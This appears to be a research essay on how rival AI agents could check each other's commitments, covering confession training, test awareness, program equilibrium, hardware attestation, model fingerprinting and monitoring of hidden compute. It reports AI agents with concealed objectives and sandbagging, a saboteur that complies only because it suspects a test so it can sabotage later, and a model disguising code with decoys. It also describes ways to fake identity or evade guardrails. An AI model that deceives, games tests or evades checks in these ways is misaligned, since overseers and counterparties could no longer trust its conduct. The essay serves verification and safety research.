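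Training can also make a model more forthcoming. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it tasks with a secret second objective, such as booking only expensive American Airlines flights, and told it to keep the objective confidential. Before the training, the model always denied having a secret objective. Afterwards, it admitted to one almost every time, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of control runs, which had no secret objective. Its answers revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

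Questioning worked best when it started with a multiple-choice question and moved on to open ones, because the model then tended to stick to its earlier admission. The training made the model more honest about the secret objective but no less likely to carry it out. The objective was written in the model's instructions, where the model could read it. A goal that comes from training may be harder to report.

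Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, addressed goals of this second kind. They planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a small add-on to its weights that made each copy describe its own behaviour. They could attach the add-on to other models derived from the same original. An investigator using it succeeded on AuditBench 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the improvement may be small.

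The add-on did better on an open replica of the model from the Marks game. Without it, the replica's answers to 100 questions revealed 2 of its 52 habits. With it, the answers revealed 16, but none stated the goal behind all the habits, which was to score well with the reward model. If B were similar, A might learn a good deal about B's habits without learning B's goal.

False confessions are a bigger problem here than in the experiment with GPT-4.1. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the add-on to the two sandbaggers from Taylor's game, 33.0% of the answers described some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% of the answers from AuditBench models that weren't sandbagging. If A had thought there was a 10% chance that B was a sandbagger, one such confession would raise that estimate to about 19%, which is reason to investigate further but hardly enough to cancel an agreement.

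Both kinds of training require B's owner to cooperate. An owner with nothing to hide might agree, since a B that confesses reliably would be easier to trust. An owner who wants to deceive A could also agree and then train B to resist. The AuditBench models had already learned to resist questioning when Shenoy and colleagues attached the add-on, but not to resist the add-on.

### Models that recognise a test

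A model can behave differently under test only to the extent that it can tell tests from real use. Current models can do this quite well. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The best score among nine leading models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model acts as an agent.

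A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *EvalDetectBench*, models that don't reason in writing before answering mention being tested less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of the test.

It is less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that explicitly mentioning alignment testing changed how a panel of 20 models judged war. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in compliance between contexts, and another which found that the suspicions models voiced had little effect on their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often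 said it was being tested.

In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, a supposed employee pressed one of the saboteurs to release another model without authorisation. The saboteur refused, after reasoning privately that the request might be a test, in which case refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later. The auditors could read this reasoning, but A would have seen only an agent that followed the rules under pressure.

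Anthropic has tried to make its audits more realistic, for example by giving the auditing agent resources from real deployments. This may help a developer test its own model, but it doesn't help A much when A asks B about its intentions before signing an agreement, because B already knows why A is asking.

### Questioning a rival's agent

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a goal changes a small part of the model that is fairly easy to interpret, whereas a goal that develops over a long training process may be spread more widely. But accidental goals may be easier to find in some ways. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that has not been trained to hide its goal might discuss it in its written reasoning.

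For A, planted goals are a realistic worry in themselves. B's owner has a motive to plant one, can train B to deny it, and can test the result against published auditing methods before B meets A. Taylor and colleagues say their game represents this case, in which a malicious developer wants to fool evaluators. Auditors did worse in that game than in the other experiments.

Both the investigator and B were fairly modest models in these experiments. A stronger investigator would ask better questions, but a stronger B would also lie more consistently, and we can't tell from these results which effect would be larger.

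Access is a more immediate obstacle. The investigators could question their targets for as long as their budgets allowed and start again whenever they liked. B could remember every question A had asked, limit A to ten questions, or refuse to answer any. Rivals sometimes grant each other more access than this, as when Anthropic and OpenAI assessed the alignment of each other's models in 2025. If most honest owners allowed such audits, a refusal would be a reason for suspicion, though an owner might also refuse in order to protect trade secrets.

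Even if A gets full access and B passes, the result applies only to the model that answered. B's owner could let A question one model and put another in charge of the cluster.

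## What can agents achieve if they can read each other's programs?

Two agents that can read each other's programs can both keep the cluster agreement in a single period, even if they will never deal with each other again and neither could detect a breach afterwards. This works because each program can base its action on what the other will do. This assumes for now that each owner discloses the program that actually runs and cannot swap it later.

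The filter that discards all of B's requests for A's machines protects A, but it doesn't protect B if A breaks the agreement. B's owner would rather install a program that keeps the agreement only if A's program does too.

### Cooperation between exact copies

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that a very short program is enough. In his example, which resembles the cluster, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to others. On the cluster, the program would compare its own text with the other program's, keep the agreement if they are identical, and break it otherwise.

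If both owners submit this program, the texts match and each owner earns 3. If B's owner submits anything else, the texts differ, so A's program breaks the agreement and B's owner earns at most 1. Neither owner can gain by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

The same method can enforce unequal deals. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome of a game in which every player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. In the cluster example, that minimum is 1. Suppose the agreed program always keeps the agreement when A runs it, keeps it only 60% of the time when B runs it, and breaks it if the texts differ. A earns 1.8 and B earns 3.8, but A has no reason to submit a different program because it would then get at most 1. So A and B may still have to bargain over which program to adopt.

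This program's weakness is that it compares text, not behaviour. If B's owner adds a single space, both programs break the agreement and each owner earns 1. Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) that the same happens if one owner writes "if the texts are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate".

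A and B could avoid this by agreeing on the exact text over their channel. That is practical for a short program that controls access to the machines, but not for whole agents that different companies have built.

### Keeping the agreement if the other program provably will

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs that look for proofs about each other. A's program searches for a mathematical proof that B's program will keep the agreement. If A's program finds a proof, it keeps the agreement too, and otherwise it breaks the agreement. The proof concerns what B's program does, so extra spaces and different variable names don't matter.

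When two such programs meet, A's program keeps the agreement only if it can prove that B's will, and B's program keeps it only if it can prove that A's will. This looks circular, as if neither program would ever find its proof.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that both searches succeed. It says that if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here P is the claim that both programs keep the agreement. The argument runs as follows:

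1. Construct a sentence S that means "if S has a proof, then both programs keep the agreement". Formal logic allows sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Together with S itself, this yields a proof that both programs keep the agreement.
3. Each program keeps the agreement if such a proof exists, because that is how its owner wrote it. So if S has a proof, both programs keep the agreement. That is what S states, so the argument up to here is a proof of S.
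4. Since S has a proof, step 2 gives a proof that both programs keep the agreement. Both programs find it and do so.

Step 3 depends on the text of the programs. If B's program always breaks the agreement, step 3 fails, so A's program finds no proof and breaks the agreement too.

In this form the programs could search forever, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof. Critch showed in 2019 that a version of the theorem still holds when each program considers only proofs up to some length, if that limit is large enough. The two programs can have different limits.

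This program protects A well. If the proof system is sound, A never keeps the agreement while B breaks it, so B earns at most 1 by breaking it, even in the rare period when A's half is worth 500 to B. As Rice's theorem suggests, some programs would keep the agreement but A can't prove it, so A's program breaks the agreement with them. B's owner can avoid this by submitting a program that is easy to analyze.

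Searching for a proof could take far too long. An alphabet of 50 symbols allows about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, and a useful proof may be much longer. But Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) point out in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that the programs can try likely proofs first. If the right proof is at the top of the list, both programs finish in a fraction of a second, so B's owner could send a proof along with the program, as with proof-carrying code. Critch and colleagues expected that two such programs could run on an ordinary computer, but listed building them as an open problem.

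### Programs that do the opposite of what they seem to

A more trusting program keeps the agreement unless it can prove that the other program will break it. This program never takes advantage of anyone, because it breaks the agreement only if the other program does too. But Critch and colleagues proved that two of these programs will both break the agreement with each other if they can search for long enough proofs.

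This again follows from Löb's theorem, where P is now the claim that both programs break the agreement. If P has a proof, both programs find it and break the agreement, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof, and both programs break the agreement. If they could consider only proofs of up to ten characters, they would find none and keep the agreement. More reasoning leaves both owners worse off here, but a trusting program with such a short search would also keep the agreement with a program that always breaks it.

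Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what happens when two of the cautious programs, which defect unless they find a proof of cooperation, meet each other. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95% guessed that the searches would fail and both programs would defect. The table shows this case and several others, assuming the programs search for long enough.

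| One program | The other program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps only if it proves the other keeps | The same | Both keep |
| Keeps unless it proves the other breaks | The same | Both break |
| Keeps only if it proves "if I keep, the other keeps" | The same | Both keep |
| Keeps only if it proves the other keeps | Keeps only if it proves "if I keep, the other keeps" | Both keep |
| Keeps unless it proves the other breaks | Breaks only if it proves "if I keep, the other breaks" | Both break |
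| Keeps only if it proves the other keeps | Keeps unless it proves the other breaks | Unknown |

In the last case, Critch and colleagues conjecture that the cautious program breaks the agreement and the trusting one keeps it, but they could not prove this. Both programs are only a few lines long, and A can read every line. Reading a program is therefore not always enough to predict what it will do when it interacts with another program that reasons about it.

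A and B should therefore break the agreement by default and keep it only if they find proof that the other will cooperate. Critch and colleagues suggest that the same may apply to human institutions. Two organisations that cooperate only because they know little about each other might stop once they become transparent.

It is uncertain how far these results extend to agents that don't reason by formal proof. Critch and colleagues show that programs can still cooperate under some uncertainty. Suppose each program looks for a proof that the other will keep the agreement with probability at least 95% and, if it finds one, keeps the agreement with probability 95% itself. Both then keep it at least 90% of the time. They also argue that the theorem requires only that agents have general abilities, such as representing their own chains of reasoning and how much effort those take. But these programs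 prove statements about probabilities, whereas a language model that reads another agent's code usually forms an impression of it without proving anything.

### Running the other program

A's program could instead run B's program and copy its action. But if B's program does the same, each one starts a simulation of the other, which starts another simulation, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small element of chance. His program works in two steps:

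1. With probability e, keep the agreement without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this program as its input, and copy what it does.

If both owners submit this program, the simulations continue until one stops at step 1. That simulation returns "keep", each program above it copies the answer, and both agents keep the agreement. Each run stops at step 1 with probability e, so the chain has 1/e runs on average, or 10 if e is 0.1. The first run is the real program, so the average number of simulations is 1/e − 1.

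Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. His program simulates the earlier rounds, so an agent running it can respond to a breach in the same period. In an ordinary repeated game, the agent can respond only in a later period, after detecting the breach.

The value of e matters because B could exploit step 1. Suppose A runs Oesterheld's program and B's owner considers submitting something else. However complicated B's program is, its effect depends only on the probability q that it breaks the agreement when it faces A's program. A keeps the agreement outright with probability e and otherwise copies a simulated B, which keeps it with probability 1 − q. So A keeps the agreement with probability

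p = e + (1 − e)(1 − q) = 1 − (1 − e)q.

If B always breaks the agreement, q is 1 and p is e. B then earns 5 with probability e and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 4e. B would earn 3 by cooperating, so breaking the agreement earns B more only if e is above 1/2.

B can do better by breaking the agreement only occasionally. B's real action and its simulated action are separate random draws, so A may simulate a B that keeps the agreement and then meet a B that breaks it. B's average payoff is

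5qp + q(1 − p) + 3(1 − q)p = 3 + q[(3e − 1) − (1 − e)q].

When q is very small, the last term hardly matters, so B gains from occasional breaches if 3e − 1 is positive, which means e > 1/3. A rare breach usually brings B 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. But the simulated B breaches with the same small probability, and A copies the simulated B with probability 1 − e. When A breaks the agreement and B keeps it, B loses 3. The gain exceeds the expected loss if 2 > 3(1 − e), which again gives e > 1/3.

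| e | Average number of runs | B's payoff if it always breaks | Most B can earn | A's payoff if B always breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 3 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.4 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.02 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

At e = 0.4, B does best by breaking the agreement about 17% of the time, but it gains very little. A smaller e protects A better against a B that always breaks the agreement, but it requires more computation. An e between 0.1 and 0.3 seems reasonable for ordinary periods.

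No value of e is safe in the period when A's half is worth 500. A rare breach would usually bring B an extra 497, while B's expected loss is at most 3 times the probability of a breach. B gains from occasional breaches at every e above zero once the temptation reaches 6. If e is 0.1 and B breaks the agreement half the time, B earns about 139 on average. For such periods, A needs the proof-based program or the exact-copy program, because both break the agreement with a B that randomizes in this way.

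A also has to prevent B's program from detecting whether it is being simulated. If the program could read the clock or identify the computer it was running on, it could keep the agreement in every simulation and break it in the real run.

### Different programs and more agents

The owners don't have to choose the same method. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proved that his program and the main proof-based programs all cooperate with one another. Suppose A uses Oesterheld's program, and B's program keeps the agreement if it can prove that A keeps it whenever B does. A's program does keep the agreement whenever B's does, either at step 1 or by copying B. B's program can prove this from the text of A's program, so both keep the agreement. The exact-copy program isn't compatible with any of the others.

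In Oesterheld's note, these pairs are equilibria for e up to 2/3, but its payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0. With those payoffs, a player gains 1 by breaking the agreement whatever the other player does, so breaking it occasionally has no advantage over breaking it every time. With the cluster's payoffs, the limit on e is 1/3.

Most of these programs also cooperate with a program that keeps the agreement unconditionally, even though they would gain more by breaking it. Barasz and colleagues designed a variant, PrudentBot, that exploits such programs. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program would cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. Critch and colleagues list a version of PrudentBot with limited computing power as an open problem. A may not want to use PrudentBot anyway, since it would defect against a B whose owner had installed an unconditional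 filter in good faith.

Simulation becomes harder with a third agent. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − e, each run starts 2 − 2e new simulations on average. With e = 0.1, that is 1.8, so the expected number of simulations grows with each level. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call this a "hydra" of simulations. Their solution, as Oesterheld explained it to Filan, is to pass the same list of random numbers to every simulation. Each level uses the next number to determine whether to stop, so all simulations at that level stop together.

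### Disclosing only part of an agent

B's owner may have good reasons not to disclose everything. B's program might contain trade secrets, and its data might reveal an urgent deadline that A could use to demand better terms. DiGiovanni and Clifton have studied conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals private information only if the other agent's program meets certain conditions.

For example, B might hold signed customer orders that prove how much of the cluster it should get. B's program could examine A's program and release the orders only if A will use them solely to divide the machines. A's program could protect A's own orders in the same way. Each program would then release its data only if the other will behave well, which is the same circular problem as before, and they might resolve it by proof or simulation.

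Agents that can read each other's programs can achieve more than they could through unverifiable claims alone. If agent B can prove its needs to agent A, it will do so when they are large. A will then assume that a silent B needs little, which gives B a reason to prove moderate needs too. But this works only if A knows that B can prove its needs. Otherwise, B may be silent because it has no proof to offer.

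If A only wants to know that its machines are safe, B can disclose just the filter and keep the rest of its program secret.

### Language models that write and read programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict what such programs will do. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, averaging 76 lines each, from a public library. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

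The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings, its accuracy fell only to 84.2%, so it was not just recognising well-known strategies by name. Mistral Small, a smaller model, was right 40.2% of the time when it had to answer immediately and 79.7% when it could reason in writing first. The models were less accurate at predicting programs that act at random.

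Newer models would probably do better, but this test is easier than A's problem. The researchers found the correct answers by running each program for ten rounds, and A could do the same. A needs to read the program to learn about situations a short run doesn't cover, such as a breach in round 500.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, write programs to play against each other. The payoffs were the same as on the cluster. In each of ten stages, each copy wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds. The copies could see their opponent's program from the previous stage, and the programs could read each other's current text while they played. The copies also played the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

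The researchers told some models simply to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive the opponent when it helped. Another language model, GPT-4o, then classified the strategies. The cooperative models mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program. The deceptive models tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that often wrote code meant to mislead. They took some advantage of the cooperative models, but did not score much better than their opponents overall.

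In one Coin Game, a deceptive model noticed that its opponent's moves were fully predictable. It planned a program to simulate the opponent's next move and gave instructions to disguise this as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic", with harmless-sounding function names and a decoy function. The finished program simulated the opponent but left out the decoy. A careful reader could have found the simulation in its 59 lines, but the disguise would be more effective in a longer program.

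These games provide only limited evidence about program equilibrium. The programs inspected each other's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models soon settled on variants of tit for tat, which need only the opponent's past moves. Because each game had ten rounds, ordinary reciprocity was enough. A single-round game would better test whether models can use each other's code to cooperate.

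The researchers came closer to this when they told DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The two sides wrote their programs independently, and the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. But the instructions suggested rough textual clues, such as counting how often the word "cooperate" appears, which a deceptive B could easily fake. Oesterheld told Filan he remembered an early tournament for such programs in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. He thought the winner contained the right words but defected.

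### Why a neural network is harder to read

In a 76-line program, A can find the line that breaks the agreement and the condition that triggers it. A trained neural network has no such line, because its behaviour comes from very many weights acting together. Nobody wrote these weights to express rules, and a single weight usually means nothing by itself. Llama 3.3 70B, the model used in most of the auditing experiments, has about 70 billion of them. A could have them all and still not know what the network would do when A's half is worth 500.

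This is a serious problem for the proof-based method, because A would need a proof covering everything the network might do in the coming period. The simulation-based method is less demanding, since A only has to run the network, perhaps just a few times if e = 0.3. But A would need enough computing power to run B's model, and B's owner would have to hand over the model, its most valuable asset. The network might also recognise that it was in a simulation. The simulation would show only what B does in the present period, and it would not deter breaches in the period that worries A most.

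The owners could instead disclose only their filters, not their networks, and make the filters conditional. Each filter would discard requests for the other owner's machines if the other owner's filter does the same, and would let them through otherwise. A and B could agree on the filters' text in advance, in which case even the exact-copy test would work, or they could use filters that come with proofs. A would still need to know that B's requests pass through the disclosed filter.

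## How can an agent show that the program it disclosed is the one it runs?

B can show A a program that keeps the agreement and then run a different one. Nisan Stiennon described this trick in a comment on *Proof of Collusion*, an essay about how future AIs might use cryptography to cooperate. An AI writes a program that cooperates if and only if the other side does, presents it as its own source code, and defects when the other side cooperates.

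On the cluster, B could send A the program that keeps the agreement only if it finds a proof that A will, but control its own jobs with a different program that breaks the agreement. A's program would correctly prove that the program it received will keep the agreement, so A would keep it and earn 0, while B would earn 5.

The essay suggests that AIs could prove facts about their own decision-making without revealing their code. Stiennon's objection also applies to these proofs, because they show that B has a program with certain properties, but not that B is that program. A hash commitment to the disclosed program has the same limitation.

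Asking B more questions about the disclosed program can't show that B runs it, because a dishonest B could answer them from the disclosed text. A needs evidence that B couldn't produce while running something else, such as a signature from hardware that B's owner doesn't control.

### A signature from the hardware

Some processors have a protected area, known as an enclave, that shields a program from all other software on the computer. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of which program someone loaded there. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, explain the procedure. If B's owner used it for the filter that discards B's requests for A's machines, it would work as follows:

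1. B's owner loads the filter into the enclave. The hardware computes a hash of the filter as it loads. This hash is the measurement.
2. A sends the filter a request that contains a new random number.
3. The filter answers, computes a hash of A's request and its own answer, and asks the hardware for a statement. The hardware puts the measurement and the second hash into the statement and signs it with a key that B's owner can't read.
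4. A checks the signature with a public key from the company behind the hardware. A also computes the measurement from the filter that B disclosed, recomputes the second hash, and compares both with the statement.

If B's owner has changed one line of the filter, the measurements won't match. If B sends an old statement, the second hash won't match, because A's random number is new. Jin and colleagues' system produces a new statement for each input and can include the input in the signed hash. They don't describe a separate random number, but A could put one in its input.

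The method depends on B's owner not having the signing key, so A has to trust whoever holds it. In Jin and colleagues' system, A must trust Amazon Web Services (AWS) to measure programs correctly and keep the key secret. An owner with physical access to the hardware may also be able to attack it directly. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary.

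Two companies that already rent servers from AWS may find this acceptable, but rival governments probably won't. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks they are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist pressure from foreign governments, or even from the suppliers' own. Stiennon suggested that audits of chip factories could help, but Cankaya points to researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of chemical impurities in it. The change added no circuits and left the layout intact, so it would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides can trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

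### What an attested program does and doesn't show

Jin and colleagues built their system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and sends messages on its owner's behalf. An owner may claim that every answer passes through a guardrail, a program that looks for unsafe or false content, but users can't see whether it does. Jin and colleagues put a public guardrail in the enclave and loaded the owner's private agent only after the hardware had measured the guardrail. Users can then confirm which guardrail ran without learning the agent's instructions.

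The researchers altered the guardrail's code ten times, and the statement and the agent's answer a hundred times each. The checks caught every change. These tests show that the software works as intended, but not whether the hardware can withstand an attack.

Generating answers and running the guardrails in an enclave took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. In one test, the average time to generate a response rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. Producing the signed statement took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 0.005 seconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because everything in the enclave has to fit in memory. The increase is large for a small chatbot but trivial for companies that rent a computing cluster.

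Jin and colleagues warn that their proof shouldn't count as proof of safety, for three reasons:

- **The guardrail makes mistakes.** Llama Guard 3, one of the two they used, caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test.
- **The guardrail is public.** A malicious owner can study it and look for ways to get harmful answers past it.
- **The measured program may have a security flaw.** The private agent, which the hardware didn't measure, could then run its own commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest that owners load only text prompts there and no executable code.

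The filter on the cluster avoids the first problem because it applies a fixed rule and doesn't have to judge whether something is harmful. It is also short enough for A to check for flaws. A language model would be a worse candidate for attestation. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a credential for what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, partly because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Even if A knew exactly which network B used, it would still have difficulty predicting what that network would do.

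An attestation also doesn't show what B will run in the future. B's owner could replace the filter a minute later, so A should ask for a new attestation in every period. Each one takes only a tenth of a second.

A bigger problem is that the statement shows only that the filter is running in some enclave. B could keep an attested filter running to satisfy A and send its real jobs by another route. A can easily prevent this if what B owes under the bargain is messages to A, such as signed payments. The attested program can create a secret signing key inside the enclave and include the matching public key in the hardware's statement. A then accepts only payments signed with the secret key, since only the attested program could have signed them. But B's jobs on the cluster aren't messages to A, so A can't protect its machines this way.

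### Recognising a model by its behaviour

In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the language model ran outside the enclave. The attested code specified which outside service to call, but users still had to decide whether to trust that service. Its provider could advertise one model and secretly use a cheaper one.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, tried to identify models from how they work on small programming tasks. Their method, LIDAR, uses three tasks with two versions each. In one task, the model has to fix a bug and confirm that the tests pass. In the second version, the first test run fails with a temporary error, and LIDAR records whether the model retries immediately, looks for the cause or changes the code. Another task contains an outdated test that contradicts the instructions, and the third shows whether the model checks its work without being told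 to. LIDAR turns the six runs into 272 measurements and compares them with reference runs of known models.

The researchers tested 24 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in three harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out the commands it chooses.

| Harness | Picked the right model out of 24 | Correctly accepted a known model | Wrongly accepted an unknown model |
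|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 75.8% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 70.8% | 11.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 73.0% | 12.3% |

For the first column of results, LIDAR had reference runs for all 24 models. The last two columns come from a harder test in which it had reference runs for only 16 of them and could also answer "unknown". The harder test is closer to A's situation, since B might use a model that A has never seen.

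Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B has substituted an unknown model for the one it advertises. With LIDAR's figures for mini-swe-agent, a match lowers that chance to about 4%. A failure to match raises it only to about 45%, because LIDAR also fails to confirm 27% of honest claims. A can reduce false acceptances only by rejecting more honest claims. With one alternative calibration, LIDAR wrongly accepted 2.5% of unknown models and correctly accepted 58.8% of known ones.

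These calculations assume that B isn't trying to fool the test. When Wang and colleagues instructed six models to hide their identity, accuracy stayed at 100% in OpenCode and fell from 97.2% to 91.7% in mini-swe-agent. They didn't test a provider that trains one model to behave like another, but they cite GhostPrint, earlier work showing that a provider can tune a weaker model to imitate a fingerprint. They also didn't test whether a provider could recognise the six tasks and send only those to the advertised model. They therefore describe their results as behavioural evidence, not attestation.

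Even a perfect match would show A only which model B uses. Two copies of the same model could treat the agreement differently if their owners gave them different instructions. If B's owner trained its model privately, A has no reference runs to compare it with.

A can get a more specific signal if B's owner cooperates in advance. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe one method in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*. A trusted auditor chooses a secret set of words for each model, then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often when it summarises its reasoning for the user. Later, the auditor counts those words in a summary to check whether it fits the advertised model.

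A provider that doesn't know the words will find the pattern harder to forge than ordinary behaviour. However, Zhang and colleagues report that the method has limits when someone heavily rewrites the summary or tries to forge it. The method also checks only the summary, so B passes if the advertised model writes B's summaries but another model makes B's decisions.

### Building a new agent together

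A wouldn't have to infer what program B runs if A had watched that program being installed. Tim Freeman proposed that an agent could prove what program it has by agreeing to be replaced. A and B would jointly monitor the construction of a new agent and confirm that it runs the agreed program. B would then shut down and hand all its resources to the new agent. In 2009, Dai suggested that A could do the same, so that both agents hand their resources to a single joint successor.

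A and B can build the successor in a place neither of them controls. A can observe it much better there than it could observe a machine in B's own building. But A has to be able to observe the construction, so messages from B aren't enough.

Dai conjectured that agents can reach the same agreements through joint construction as by reading each other's source code. On the cluster, each owner could submit a plan for the joint agent and a fallback to use if the two plans differ. With "break" as the fallback, this procedure can enforce the same deals as Tennenholtz's exact-copy program.

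The joint agent could remove the temptation that worries A most. In the rare period when A's half of the cluster is worth 500 to B's owner, it could give B's owner the whole cluster and compensate A's owner with extra machines in other periods.

A might worry about handing over its machines before B does. Dai's solution was to program the joint agent so that, if B hands over nothing, it uses A's machines exactly as A would have, which means A loses nothing by going first.

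This works if A can see that B has failed to hand over its resources, but not if B hands over everything it declared and secretly keeps something else, such as a second set of computers or a copy of itself. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, and that nobody can guarantee an agent is the only one of its kind unless something ties it to particular hardware. A could therefore watch B shut down while another copy of B keeps running elsewhere.

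How serious this is depends on what B is supposed to hand over. B can't easily keep access to the cluster, because the joint agent can change all the passwords and keys as soon as it takes over. B can hide money and undeclared computers much more easily. The owners must also agree on a design for the joint agent, and if it has to run in several distant places, its copies may diverge.

### Ruling out a second program

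Even a flawless attestation of B's filter doesn't show what B's other machines are doing. To conclude that nothing else is running, A has to know how much hardware B has and account for all of it.

Suppose B declares 150 machines of its own and its reported jobs need 100 of them. A could keep the other 50 busy with puzzles that are hard to solve and easy to check. For example, A could ask for an input that contains A's latest random number and whose binary hash begins with 50 zeros. B would need about 2⁵⁰ attempts on average, or roughly 10¹⁵, while A could check the answer with one hash calculation. If the 50 machines together make 10¹² attempts per second, each puzzle would occupy them for about 19 minutes on average.

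This depends on A knowing how fast B can compute. Specialised chips, like those for mining bitcoin, compute hashes far faster than ordinary processors. B could buy a few of them to solve the puzzles and leave its 50 machines free. B might also have understated the speed of its machines or found a faster method. Even an honest B would waste a lot of electricity and have no spare capacity in an emergency. It might accept this during a short and important negotiation, but it would be unlikely to accept it for a year.

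Memory is harder to fake. Cankaya describes a method in which A fills all of a machine's memory with random data that B can't compress, then asks B to return randomly chosen pieces within a very short time. If B has overwritten 5% of the data to make room for another program, the chance that 100 requests all miss the overwritten part is 0.6%. B can't get around this by storing the missing data on another machine, because fetching it would take 1 to 2 microseconds even over a very fast network, compared with about 0.1 microseconds to read local memory.

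A can't measure such small differences over an ordinary internet connection, where delays are thousands of times longer, so its timer has to be close to B's machines. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet used timing to tell one server's memory from another's. The process also interrupts B's work. Filling the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives takes hours.

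A less disruptive option is to compare what B's hardware could have produced with what B reports it produced. If B's machines could have generated a billion words in a day and B reports 600 million, A can ask what they did the rest of the time. But machines are often idle or inefficient, so B will usually have a plausible excuse for a modest gap.

### Recording what leaves a data centre

Hidden work is of little use to B's owner if the results can't leave the building. Cankaya therefore proposes that a data centre's cables carry devices that record everything going in and out. The proposal is a working draft for governments that don't trust each other at all, but two companies could use the same system. If A wanted to check B's data centre, it would work like this:

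1. The devices compute hashes of all the traffic and send A only the hashes. They are too simple to interpret the traffic, which makes them hard to hack.
2. B's owner stores the traffic itself, along with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
3. Some time later, A picks a few hashes at random. B's owner has to supply the matching data to a sealed room inside the data centre.
4. The room contains at least three separate computers. A trusts one of them, B's owner trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation and judges whether the agreement allows it.
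5. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Optical splitters copy every outgoing signal, so B's owner can confirm that A's devices send nothing except the correct hashes. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which both sides can inspect under a microscope. Cankaya would replace the sealed room with cryptographic proofs if the computation they require falls far enough.

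If 300 random checks find nothing, A can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the recorded work breaks the agreement. With 3,000 checks, the limit falls to 0.1%. These figures are the same for a small data centre and a huge one. But spot checks like these will usually miss a very rare breach.

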